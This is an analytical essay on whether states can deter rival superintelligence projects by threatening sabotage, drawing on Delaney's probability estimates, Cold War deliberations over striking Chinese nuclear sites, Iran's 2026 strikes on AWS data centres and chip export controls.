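He also finds the argument circular. According to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. But without inspections they can't tell when a rival has crossed the line, so the threat isn't credible enough to win the inspections. A state could avoid this circularity by threatening something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis calls this unprecedented, and other states would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

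Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test it. Laws rely on words like "reasonable" and still restrain people. Delaney observes that nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably fly more aggressively if there were never any response. If all else fails, a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

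These examples support the claim that ambiguity about a response can make a rival more careful, but Hendrycks and Khoja need deterrence to work even when it is unclear whether the act being deterred has happened. Everyone would recognise an attack on the American power grid, even if they weren't sure how the United States would respond. In AI research, a Chinese official might believe that American researchers had handed their work over to machines while the researchers believed they were still in charge. If the two sides disagree about what has happened, the first sabotage may look like an unprovoked attack.

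Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Other states can monitor these more easily, but the rule would also block useful AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a similar plan he later wrote with Scher and other colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances while keeping access to current, safe applications. Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to earlier lines, and argue that the inspections they want would make such lines enforceable.

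### Months of delay

Even a state that sees the danger clearly and decides to act might fail to do enough damage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the victim can rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere. It might also spread the work over many sites or put it underground. Developers who discover tampering with a training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached, though it is often treated as the standard example of a successful cyberattack.

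In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects slowed, but neither stopped. He admits that this is a small sample, and the participants in a game can't show what a real attack would achieve. Still, he had not yet seen a scenario in which sabotage, or even physical strikes, halted AI development.

The defenders reply that AI development was unusually vulnerable to sabotage when they wrote. It depended on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that the developer could otherwise spend on getting ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja also set MAIM the modest goal of holding off destabilising projects for some years while states build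 something more reliable.

Delay may be worth more than the critics allow. A country becomes dominant by being far ahead of everyone else, not by reaching some fixed level of AI. If the United States leads by six months and China sets it back by six months, China has caught up without stopping US development. But if both sides sabotage each other, as the teams in the exercises did, the gap may stay the same.

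Fear of retaliation may deter sabotage more than the technical obstacles do. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney argue that China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They point out that the United States could fortify its projects, conceal their progress and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Attacks on nuclear programmes provide some evidence of how believable a threat of physical strikes would be.

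### When failure costs little more than giving up

Rehman and colleagues make an objection that would apply even if sabotage always worked. A state loses its AI project whether it halts the project or has it sabotaged. If the two losses are about the same, the threat of sabotage gives the state little reason to halt.

In the basic condition for deterrence, p > G/(G + L), L is the *extra* loss from being punished compared with holding back. L was 60 in the earlier examples, but it might be 10 or 5 if a sabotaged challenger loses only the money and effort it has already spent.

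| Extra loss from sabotage (L) | Chance of sabotage needed to deter, with G = 20 |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

This calculation uses invented values and is inferred from the RAND argument, which does not include it. It shows why the doubts about observation and effectiveness matter so much for MAIM. If the only penalty is that the project fails, the threatener has to catch and stop nearly every attempt.

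A state can raise L by threatening more than the project. Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to do this to work, and that it would then lose the main advantage of denial, which is that strategists often consider denial less likely to escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't prevent the race. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, and may choose safer methods if the threats focus on the riskiest ones. If it fortifies its projects and refuses to negotiate, other states will at least know what it intends.

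Holding back may also have a downside, as it did for Japan in 1941. A government that stops its own project while its rival continues may fear that the rival will dominate it. MAIM can reduce this fear if both sides really do hold back. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably also accept limits on its own. If China attacked while continuing to race, the United States would have little reason to comply.

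### Delaney's 25 per cent

Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has tried to put a number on all this. He assumes that the United States leads and China considers sabotage, though he notes that the roles could be reversed. He then multiplies three probabilities:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

Delaney estimates a 0.7 chance that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He assumes that China will watch American progress closely and that a takeoff will last months or years, giving China time to notice it. He goes no higher because influential people in China seem more sceptical that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, and because officials may find talk of total dominance too speculative. Nuclear weapons might also protect China, even from a superintelligent opponent.

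The first 0.6 is the chance that China, if it has this fear, attacks and delays American development by at least six months. China would have a strong motive to attack, because it could hardly trust the United States to respect its sovereignty later. But it would fear escalation, might hope to catch up by copying or stealing American models, and would have to break strong habits of restraint between nuclear powers.

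The last 0.6 is the chance that the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war. Delaney reasons that most Americans would rather avoid a nuclear war than achieve dominance, and that a mutual slowdown would still meet most American goals. However, politicians may see yielding as weakness, or the projects may survive the attacks well enough to continue.

Changing one number at a time moves the result as follows:

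| Number changed | If lower | If higher |
|---|---|---|
| China expects disempowerment (0.7) | 0.4 gives 14% | 0.9 gives 32% |
| China acts (0.6) | 0.3 gives 13% | 0.9 gives 38% |
| United States yields (0.6) | 0.3 gives 13% | 0.9 gives 38% |

In practice, the numbers would rise or fall together. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. If a public American promise to retaliate lowered both of the last two numbers to 0.4, the result would fall to 11 per cent. If both rose to 0.8, it would be 45 per cent.

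Readers of his post disagreed in both directions. One put the chance that China would be worried enough to attack at 0.9, the chance of milder sabotage at 0.95 and the chance that the United States would not escalate severely at 0.7, which makes about 60 per cent. For the most extreme attacks, the same reader lowered the 0.95 to 0.2, which makes about 13 per cent (the comment gives 17). Much of the difference between this reader and Delaney comes from what each counts, since China could easily carry out milder sabotage without causing a six-month delay. Another reader thought 0.7 much too high, because elderly party leaders would be unlikely to feel sure enough of disempowerment to risk a war over it.

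Delaney describes the 25 per cent as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, but it is the chance that China attacks, causes a delay that long and makes the United States back down. His second number already requires the six-month delay, so by his figures the chance of that delay is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, whether or not the United States yields afterwards.

That is compellence, not deterrence. If fear of sabotage kept the United States from ever racing, there would be no attack, and the multiplication would miss the case in which the threat worked best. Delaney recognises this possibility, but his three numbers don't cover it, nor do they cover sabotage by a China that merely wants to keep up. So 25 per cent is a reasonable estimate for one route to restraint, but probably too low for all the routes together.

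### What the threat assumes about allies

Most of this debate concerns two countries. Abecassis explicitly leaves third parties out of his analysis, and Delaney simplifies to the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja say the minimal version of MAIM needs no new treaties and works whether or not states cooperate. If any one state can disable the project, losing an ally doesn't remove the threat of sabotage.

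This is only partly true, because it depends on how reliable one state's sabotage is. Suppose two states each have an independent 0.6 chance of successfully sabotaging a racing rival. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.4 × 0.4), or 0.84. If one state drops out, the chance falls to 0.6. When being sabotaged leaves the rival 60 worse off than giving up would, a 0.25 chance of sabotage is enough to deter it, so one state suffices. When the extra loss is only 10, the threshold rises to 0.67, and deterrence takes both states. So if Rehman and colleagues are right that being sabotaged is little worse than giving up, MAIM may need a coalition after all. None of these authors makes this argument, which combines the RAND objection with the arithmetic of threats that any one state can carry out.

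**A third state attacks.** Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it can't compete otherwise. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. We can only infer how this would affect an understanding between Washington and Beijing. If Russia secretly damaged an American data centre and the United States blamed China, American leaders would conclude that keeping to the agreement had not protected them. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a threat can deter without attribution, but a promise not to attack those who comply gives little reassurance if nobody can tell who broke it.

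**Allies share a project.** Hendrycks and Khoja observe that a recursion would alarm even the friends of the country that started it, because they too would suffer from a loss of control. This suggests that a shared project might calm them, by giving them access to the system and some say over its safety. For China, a shared project would make sabotage both more dangerous and more tempting. An attack on a site in an allied country could bring that country into the conflict, but a whole alliance with superintelligence is more frightening than one country with it. Allies may also be easier targets. One of Delaney's readers suggests that China might find it easier to attack American interests abroad, such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

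**Two of three rivals make a pact.** The inference in this case goes furthest beyond the texts. Suppose the United States, China and Russia all fear sabotage from one another, and two of them agree to leave each other's projects alone. Each of the two then has only one potential saboteur to worry about, and may be readier to race. Britain gained a similar freedom when it settled with France and Russia. Sabotage by the excluded state would be the only remaining check on the other two projects, and that state might decide to attack before they advanced further. A pact in which the two also agreed to slow down and let the third inspect their work would be much less threatening. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* discusses a version with many states, which would declare in advance what would make them intervene.

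## Threats to strike a rival's programme, from Chinese nuclear sites to data centres

In 1963 and 1964, before China had tested a nuclear bomb, American officials considered attacking its nuclear facilities and asked Moscow how the Soviet Union would react. Soviet officials considered an attack in 1969, when China had a small nuclear force, and asked Washington the same question. Neither country attacked. The threat to bomb data centres under MAIM is a threat of preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. In 2026 Iran put several data centres out of service for months, but it did so during a war and not to stop an AI project.

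### Kennedy looks for Soviet help

Burr and Richelson reconstruct the American debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In January 1963 President Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the test-ban talks with Moscow was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. The next day Averell Harriman, his ambassador-at-large, suggested that the two superpowers could together compel China to stop by "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

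The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported in April on options ranging from sabotage by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan to a naval blockade, air attacks and the use of a nuclear weapon. The Chiefs thought open military force was unrealistic because China might retaliate, or might not keep to a test ban it had been forced to sign. But they thought that if the United States bombed the nuclear sites, Soviet cooperation could decide whether China escalated or quickly gave in.

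To win that cooperation from the Soviet Union, the United States might have had to let down several of its allies. In May, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, proposed a private talk about China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin complained instead about the multilateral force, a planned fleet of NATO missiles that would have given West Germany a say in nuclear decisions. Kennedy was willing to consider dropping the plan, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

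In July Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate the test ban. Kennedy told him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant an attack. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, since the countries without them shouted the loudest. It would also have been hard for him to agree, because a Chinese delegation had just broken off talks with his government, and other communist parties would have been appalled to learn that he was discussing action against China with the Americans.

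### What else held the Americans back

American planning went on without the Soviets. By December 1963 the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, had visited Washington that September and proposed a commando raid, with the Americans providing transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to such distant sites without being shot down. He wanted better intelligence first, to avoid repeating the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba.

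Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, was questioning whether an attack was worth the trouble. He concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia. American weapons could reach China while Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, so China's leaders would have to be careful. In April 1964 he completed a study of the possible attacks and found several problems:

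- The United States might not know where all the important sites were.
- An attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.
- Other countries would condemn an unprovoked attack, and Soviet acceptance was "highly unlikely".

On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China test a nuclear bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone. They left open the options of attacking if the two countries began fighting for some other reason and of approaching Moscow once more. The president agreed. Ten days later Bundy raised the matter again with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who answered that Chinese nuclear weapons did not matter against either superpower. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

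The test showed that American intelligence analysts had been wrong about both the timing and the material of China's bomb. In August they had predicted that China would not test before the end of the year. They also expected a plutonium bomb, made with material from a reactor they thought they had found at Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium, which the plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January. Robert Johnson had thought that plant might never be finished. A raid on Baotou alone would not have affected the uranium supply.

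Burr and Richelson think Dobrynin's second refusal effectively settled the argument over an attack. But the president had already ruled out attacking alone, faced an election in November, and was anxious to avoid a war with China over Vietnam, so even Soviet agreement might not have changed his mind. Bundy later insisted that it had all been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The documents show that the planning was serious, but they can't show that either president would have ordered an attack.

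### Moscow asks the same question

By 1969 China and the Soviet Union were openly hostile. On the night of 1 March about 300 Chinese soldiers hid on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and the next day ambushed a Soviet border patrol. According to a study by CNA, an American research organisation, Mao Zedong mainly wanted to deter Soviet pressure on China. The Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous August and then claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries.

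The ambush had the opposite effect. Soviet forces fought back two weeks later, and Soviet officials began to combine offers of border talks with hints of a nuclear strike, especially on China's nuclear sites, as CNA describes. This was compellence, since Moscow wanted China to negotiate.

*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, a collection of American documents edited by Burr (2001), records a conversation from August of that year. Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear facilities. The department called the question a "curiosity" and put the chance of an attack at less than fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed and wrote in the margin of a memo that "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly."

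American officials weren't sure how they wanted to answer. William Hyland, on Kissinger's staff, said a limited war between the Soviet Union and China would not be a disaster for the United States and might solve the problem of the Chinese bomb. Academic consultants to the State Department worried that a Soviet attack would destabilise Asia and Europe, and that China would suspect the Americans of colluding in it. They advised the government to avoid "any whiff of collusion", and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, made that point in a public speech a few days later.

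At the end of September Kissinger asked Nixon to approve guidance telling American diplomats to deplore reports of a planned Soviet strike. Nixon initialled the request, but Burr found no clear evidence that the guidance went out. By then the Soviet and Chinese prime ministers had met at Beijing airport and the danger was receding. The United States signalled disapproval, but so faintly and so late that no one can be confident it prevented an attack.

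The question had more effect in Beijing. Soviet officials also sounded out other governments, and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), China's leaders found the threat credible once they heard about this. They put their nuclear forces on full alert, for the only time in the country's history, and by October they had left the capital. Border talks began that month, after China dropped its demand that Moscow first admit the old border treaties were unequal. CIA analysts thought Beijing had "flinched". Maurice Schumann, the French foreign minister, had told Nixon that the Soviets were only trying to "scare China stiff". If he was right, the Soviets only needed China to find out that they had asked, whether or not Washington approved.

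If Moscow did consider a real attack, it had other reasons to hold back. State Department specialists pointed out that a strike on nuclear sites could not permanently remove the Chinese military threat. China had about 59 poorly equipped divisions near the border and was counting on their numbers to deter even a nuclear attack. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told a Pakistani visitor that China would respond with a war that would "know no boundaries".

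The Soviet threat brought China to the talks, though the two sides took more than a decade to reach a settlement. It also gave China a reason to seek help from the United States, much as the German fleet had given Britain a reason to settle its differences with France and Russia. That autumn Nixon withdrew a destroyer patrol from the Taiwan Strait and told Beijing so through Pakistan. China released two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters. Within a few years, China and the United States were on better terms with each other than either was with the Soviet Union.

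### Iran hits Amazon's data centres

At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. The places it hit included sites belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies. According to *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, a Reuters report published by Zawya, this was the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre.

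| 2026 | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| March | Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it | AWS |
| April | A second group of data centres in Bahrain was disrupted, and AWS's whole Bahrain region became unavailable | AWS |
| July | Cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain | Iran |
| September | AWS could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of its three zones in the UAE | AWS |

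The March strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and in some places the water used to fight the fires did further harm. About a dozen core cloud services failed. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app stopped working at the same time, though the bank didn't directly blame AWS. The July entry rests on a claim by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, reported in TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). AWS says it lost the Bahrain region in April.

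Cloud companies protect customers by spreading data across "availability zones", each a cluster of one or more data centres, so that one zone can fail without taking the others down. One zone in Bahrain was damaged in March and a second failed in April, and AWS said the combined damage was more than its services were designed to withstand. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* carries a Reuters report that AWS had given up on recovering data customers had left in Bahrain. But most customers had moved their work elsewhere after the first strike, as AWS had recommended.

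Iran gave a military reason for the attacks. The Revolutionary Guards published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. *Popravak podatkovnih centara u UAE-u i Bahreinu trajat će mjesecima*, an article on the Croatian technology site Bug, reports that the Guards told state media the strikes were meant to determine the sites' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. That explanation does not suggest that Iran was trying to slow AI development.

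The strikes are good evidence of the damage an attack can do, but poor evidence about deterrence. Six months later, even a company as rich as AWS still couldn't repair some of the drone damage, which supports the view that physical attacks could cause long delays. But customers who moved in time lost little, because AWS had spare capacity in other countries. A developer with most of its chips at one site could not move so easily. As for deterrence, Iran was already under attack, so it could expect little extra punishment for hitting a data centre, whereas a state at peace would be risking a war.

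### What CNAS proposes

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published Jacob Stokes's study *Superpowers and AGI*. It examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, could affect the rivalry between the United States and China. It recommends that the United States conduct a scenario exercise "to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. At an online event Stokes went a little further, saying that American agencies should begin to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. Press reports focused on the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centres.

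Other parts of the study weaken the case for a strike. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a country that had it might still fail to turn it into wealth and power. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI research in the way it guides Silicon Valley. An American government that attacked to stop China from racing to AGI might therefore hit research with a different aim. Stokes recommends better ways to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems, which might reduce that danger. But he warns that AGI may emerge gradually and be impossible to observe.

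CNAS also advises the US government to prepare to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. If that is feasible, the United States has less to fear from coming second and less reason to attack.

An exercise commits nobody to a strike, and it might well persuade officials that a strike would be a bad idea, as Robert Johnson's studies persuaded some of his colleagues. But Chinese officials can read the recommendation too, and it may alarm them. In 1969 a question that Soviet diplomats had presented as hypothetical alarmed China.

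### When would a state attack a nuclear power's AI project?

The decision can be written as a simple comparison. Let V be what the attacker would gain by stopping or delaying the project, and s the chance that the strike succeeds. Let C be the diplomatic cost, e the chance that the strike leads to a major war, and W the loss from that war. Attacking is better than waiting if

s × V > C + e × W

which means that the chance of war has to be lower than (s × V − C) / W. The table uses invented values, with W at 1,000.

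| Situation | V | s | C | Highest acceptable chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 0.6 | 10 | 2% |
| Attacker fears permanent domination | 100 | 0.6 | 10 | 5% |
| Attacker doubts the strike will work | 50 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Allies and neutral states turn against the attacker | 50 | 0.6 | 25 | 0.5% |

In 1964 nearly every term favoured restraint. Robert Johnson had argued that V was small and that a strike would only buy time, while acting without the Soviets made both C and e larger. China did not yet have nuclear weapons. If a government wouldn't bomb a rival in those circumstances, it is hard to imagine it bombing one with a large nuclear arsenal unless it saw far more at stake.

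People who expect superintelligence to bring total dominance do see far more at stake. James Fearon, a political scientist, disputes their premise in Perry World House's collection. He argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike, or build a perfect defence against them. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep important systems off computer networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker could never test its whole plan in advance. If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still use its nuclear weapons to protect itself from invasion, so V is smaller than it looks. Those weapons also keep W high for anyone thinking of attacking.

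But leaders' decisions in a crisis depend on whether they believe this. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a government might attack because it fears a disarming strike that is technically impossible. Miles Brundage warns that a state which thinks its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Its position would then resemble Japan's in 1941, when waiting seemed almost as bad as losing. Kennedy and Robert Johnson came to very different conclusions about how much a Chinese bomb mattered, and Kennedy never saw Johnson's study. China's later behaviour supported Johnson's conclusion. A similar study of AI would be most useful before a crisis, while leaders still have time to read it.

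A threat to strike deters only if the target knows about it, but an attack works better as a surprise. In September 1964 William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of state, suggested that Rusk hint in a speech at an attack on China's nuclear sites. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China to defend them, give it an excuse for building the bomb and frighten everyone else. Under MAIM, states would announce their threats in advance, and so would have to accept that the sites will be harder to hit if the threats fail to deter.

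### Data centres on an ally's soil

American companies are building data centres in other countries, including the UAE, where Microsoft plans to have invested $15 billion by the end of 2029. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that such sites may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. An attack on an American data centre in Virginia would be an attack on the United States, but if one in the Gulf were attacked, the United States and the host country would have to decide who should respond.

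The attacker may prefer the site abroad for that reason. Hitting a small country without nuclear weapons seems less likely to start a nuclear war than hitting the American mainland, so e is lower. In 1964 the Americans had a similar worry, that China would answer an attack on its own territory by hitting Taiwan.

How well the two allies can deter an attack depends on whether they need each other's consent to respond. Suppose the host would agree to a response with a chance of 0.5 and the United States with a chance of 0.6, each deciding independently. If both must agree, perhaps because American aircraft would fly from the host's bases, the chance of a response is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, just above the 0.25 needed to deter in the earlier examples. If the host becomes more nervous and its chance of agreeing falls to 0.4, the chance of a response falls to 0.24, which is too low to deter. If either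 could respond alone, the same change would lower the chance of a response only from 0.80 to 0.76.

Countries that host data centres have good reason to be nervous. They provide the land and electricity, and their citizens live near the target, but the systems inside may mostly serve foreigners. A host might ask for air defences or a firmer promise of protection, or it might decide that the most advanced AI projects aren't worth the danger. The UAE is considering spreading a major AI project over several sites and putting parts of it underground, according to The Times of Israel. That would make an attack less likely to succeed, but it might also make a rival that feared the project more suspicious of what the buildings are for.

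The United States could make its promise more believable by stationing troops near the sites, as Chiang Kai-shek did at Quemoy. An attacker would then risk killing American soldiers, and an American president would find it hard to do nothing. But this only works on an enemy who still hopes to avoid war with the United States. American bases in the Gulf didn't protect Amazon's data centres from Iran, which was firing at the host countries partly because of those bases.

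### Lowering the pressure to strike

Mueller describes three kinds of ways to avert an attack on AI development: protecting the project, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the potential attacker. Frelinger and Mueller's plan to make the AI industry more resilient belongs mainly to the first. The leading country could pursue the other two by declaring how it would respond to an attack and by showing restraint.

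**Demonstrated restraint.** If the leader shows its rivals that it has slowed its riskiest work, they have less to gain from a strike. In the table above, halving V from 100 to 50 cuts the highest acceptable chance of war from 5 per cent to 2. Perry World House lists transparency and technology-sharing agreements among the possible inducements. CNAS notes that in May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders told their officials to set up a channel for talks on AI, which governments could also use.

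Promises alone would probably achieve little. On the day of its first test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, but five years later Soviet officials were asking foreign governments about a strike on its nuclear sites. China had kept its promise, but it had also ambushed a Soviet patrol. A rival judges the leader's intentions from everything the leader does, so a pause in one laboratory won't reassure anyone who suspects that the work continues in another. Restraint also gives up part of the lead. If the rival uses the time to catch up and then races ahead, the leader will regret holding back, and the next leader will be less willing to try it.

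The leader can also declare in advance which AI sites it would defend and roughly how it would respond to an attack. For sites abroad, it could agree with each host on who decides on a response and whether either can act alone. This would remove some of the doubt an attacker might hope to exploit and force the allies to argue about their obligations before a crisis.

Such a policy would work best against missile and drone attacks, which are hard to disguise. Mueller points out that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination could stay hidden, and that threats to punish limited or deniable attacks are hard to make credible. Nobody would believe a threat of massive retaliation for every failed training run, since training runs also fail by accident, but a threat to respond modestly to a proven attack is easier to believe.

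Each measure also carries a risk without the other. A leader that promises to retaliate for any attack but keeps its most advanced work secret may alarm its rivals as much as if it had fortified its data centres. If it accepts inspections without a policy of response, the inspectors may show a hostile government what to hit. A leader that wants to be open about its projects therefore needs to set the policy before inspections begin.

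## Chip export controls and the allies who make the tools

Export controls can slow a rival's AI projects without anyone attacking a data centre, but the United States needs other countries' help to apply them. Since October 2022 it has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Some of the most important machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, whose rules have allowed more sales to China than the US government would like. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would set allied governments a deadline to match the American controls and extend those controls to their firms if they refused.

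### Who controls each step

| Step | Main suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | United States |
| Making the processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML; Nikon | Netherlands; Japan |
| Other tools, which deposit, etch and inspect layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |

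The United States can extend its export controls to chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea because those plants use American tools and software. It has less control over lithography. In 2019, CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* described lithography as the primary chokepoint in China's AI chip supply and the tools that American and Japanese firms dominate as secondary chokepoints.

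The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them. An older type uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength and prints coarser patterns. Immersion machines sharpen the image by putting a layer of water between the lens and the silicon wafer. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reports that ASML accounts for 90 per cent of shipments of immersion machines. The machines contain American parts, including light sources from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in California.

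Chinese chipmakers can't buy EUV machines, but they can get finer features from an immersion machine by exposing the most critical layers two, three or four times. The Chinese company SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022. This method is expensive. Industry insiders quoted in the Hindustan Times (*Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*) think only about 40 per cent of the chips on a wafer work, half the usual rate. Still, Ball (2025) told a House committee that every AI chip made by companies like Huawei, and the memory that goes with it, is made with ASML's immersion machines.

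### Seven years of controls

The oldest of these restrictions has held up best. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China, and it has kept the ban ever since. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the partisan American newsletter amuse on X, the United States could not block the sale itself because the machine contained too few American parts, so it showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that by 2026 China had an EUV prototype but had made no chips with it.

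In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and many chipmaking tools to China. ASML and its Japanese competitors could still sell China much of the equipment that American companies could not. At a meeting in Washington in January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict some exports of lithography machines too. The deal was informal, and SemiAnalysis complained at the time, in *The Gaps in the New China Lithography*, that nobody had said which older DUV machines it covered.

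Japan and the Netherlands issued their own rules in 2023. The Dutch rules covered ASML's best immersion machines, and in September 2024 the Dutch also took over licensing for two older models, which the United States had been handling. Fedasiuk and Torres think the delay gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile. Some Chinese firms can still buy one of those older models, the NXT:1980i, to make ordinary chips. Ball says the machines end up in storage or on more advanced production lines once they reach China.

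American policy on the chips themselves became less strict. Nvidia had designed weaker versions for China to comply with the rules. The Trump administration blocked one of these, the H20, in 2025, then let sales resume. Phenomenal World (October 2025) described a new priority of exporting American chips, data storage and AI models around the world. The administration later allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200, case by case, in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

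By late 2026 policy was tightening again. Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, though it sold $2.4 billion worth of less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. In November the Commerce Department took a first step towards keeping Chinese firms from renting large clusters of advanced chips in other countries.

### Estimates of compute and machines

In October 2026 Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimated American compute at more than 30 million "H100 equivalents", a unit based on a 2022 Nvidia chip, and China's at about one million. He called everyone's numbers hazy. His figure for China covers Chinese-designed chips inside the country, so it seems to leave out imported and smuggled ones. He said Chinese companies can also use almost another million in data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere in the region, which would reduce the American lead from 30 to 1 to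 about 15 to 1. His colleague Jordan Schneider suggested 10 to 1 as the worst case, which would mean China has about three million.

Nick Brown, who co-founded the Center for Technology and Statecraft, estimates that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025. Fedasiuk and Torres reach the same figure for 2024 by a short calculation. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines that year, and they put the Chinese share at 70 per cent:

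129 × 0.7 = 90

China's share is the uncertain part. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found only that a majority of ASML's immersion machines went to China in 2024, which could mean as few as 65. However, the Hindustan Times article cites an estimate of 340 or more DUV machines in Chinese plants, up from fewer than half that number at the end of 2023. That increase of at least 170 roughly fits two years of imports at Brown's rate.

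Using a model of what these machines can produce, Brown concludes that even if China used every machine it already has for AI chips, it would make only about a tenth as many of them as the United States through 2035. If China keeps importing machines at the recent rate, it comes close to parity in ten years in some scenarios. Those scenarios assume that American production levels off and that China gives priority to AI chips, and Brown does not claim that they are likely.

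### Is this deterrence?

An export control already in force reduces China's capability whatever China does. To influence China's behaviour, the United States has to threaten something worse or offer to ease the controls. The controls have served several aims, only some of which involve a threat or a promise.

| Aim | Example | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Limit China's chip production | Ban on EUV machines | Removes capability |
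| Keep China dependent on American chips | Sales of the H20 and H200 | Leaves something to threaten later |
| Win concessions from China | One-year suspension in 2025 of a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted firms | Promises relief |
| Bring allies into line | Deadline in the MATCH Act | Threatens allies |

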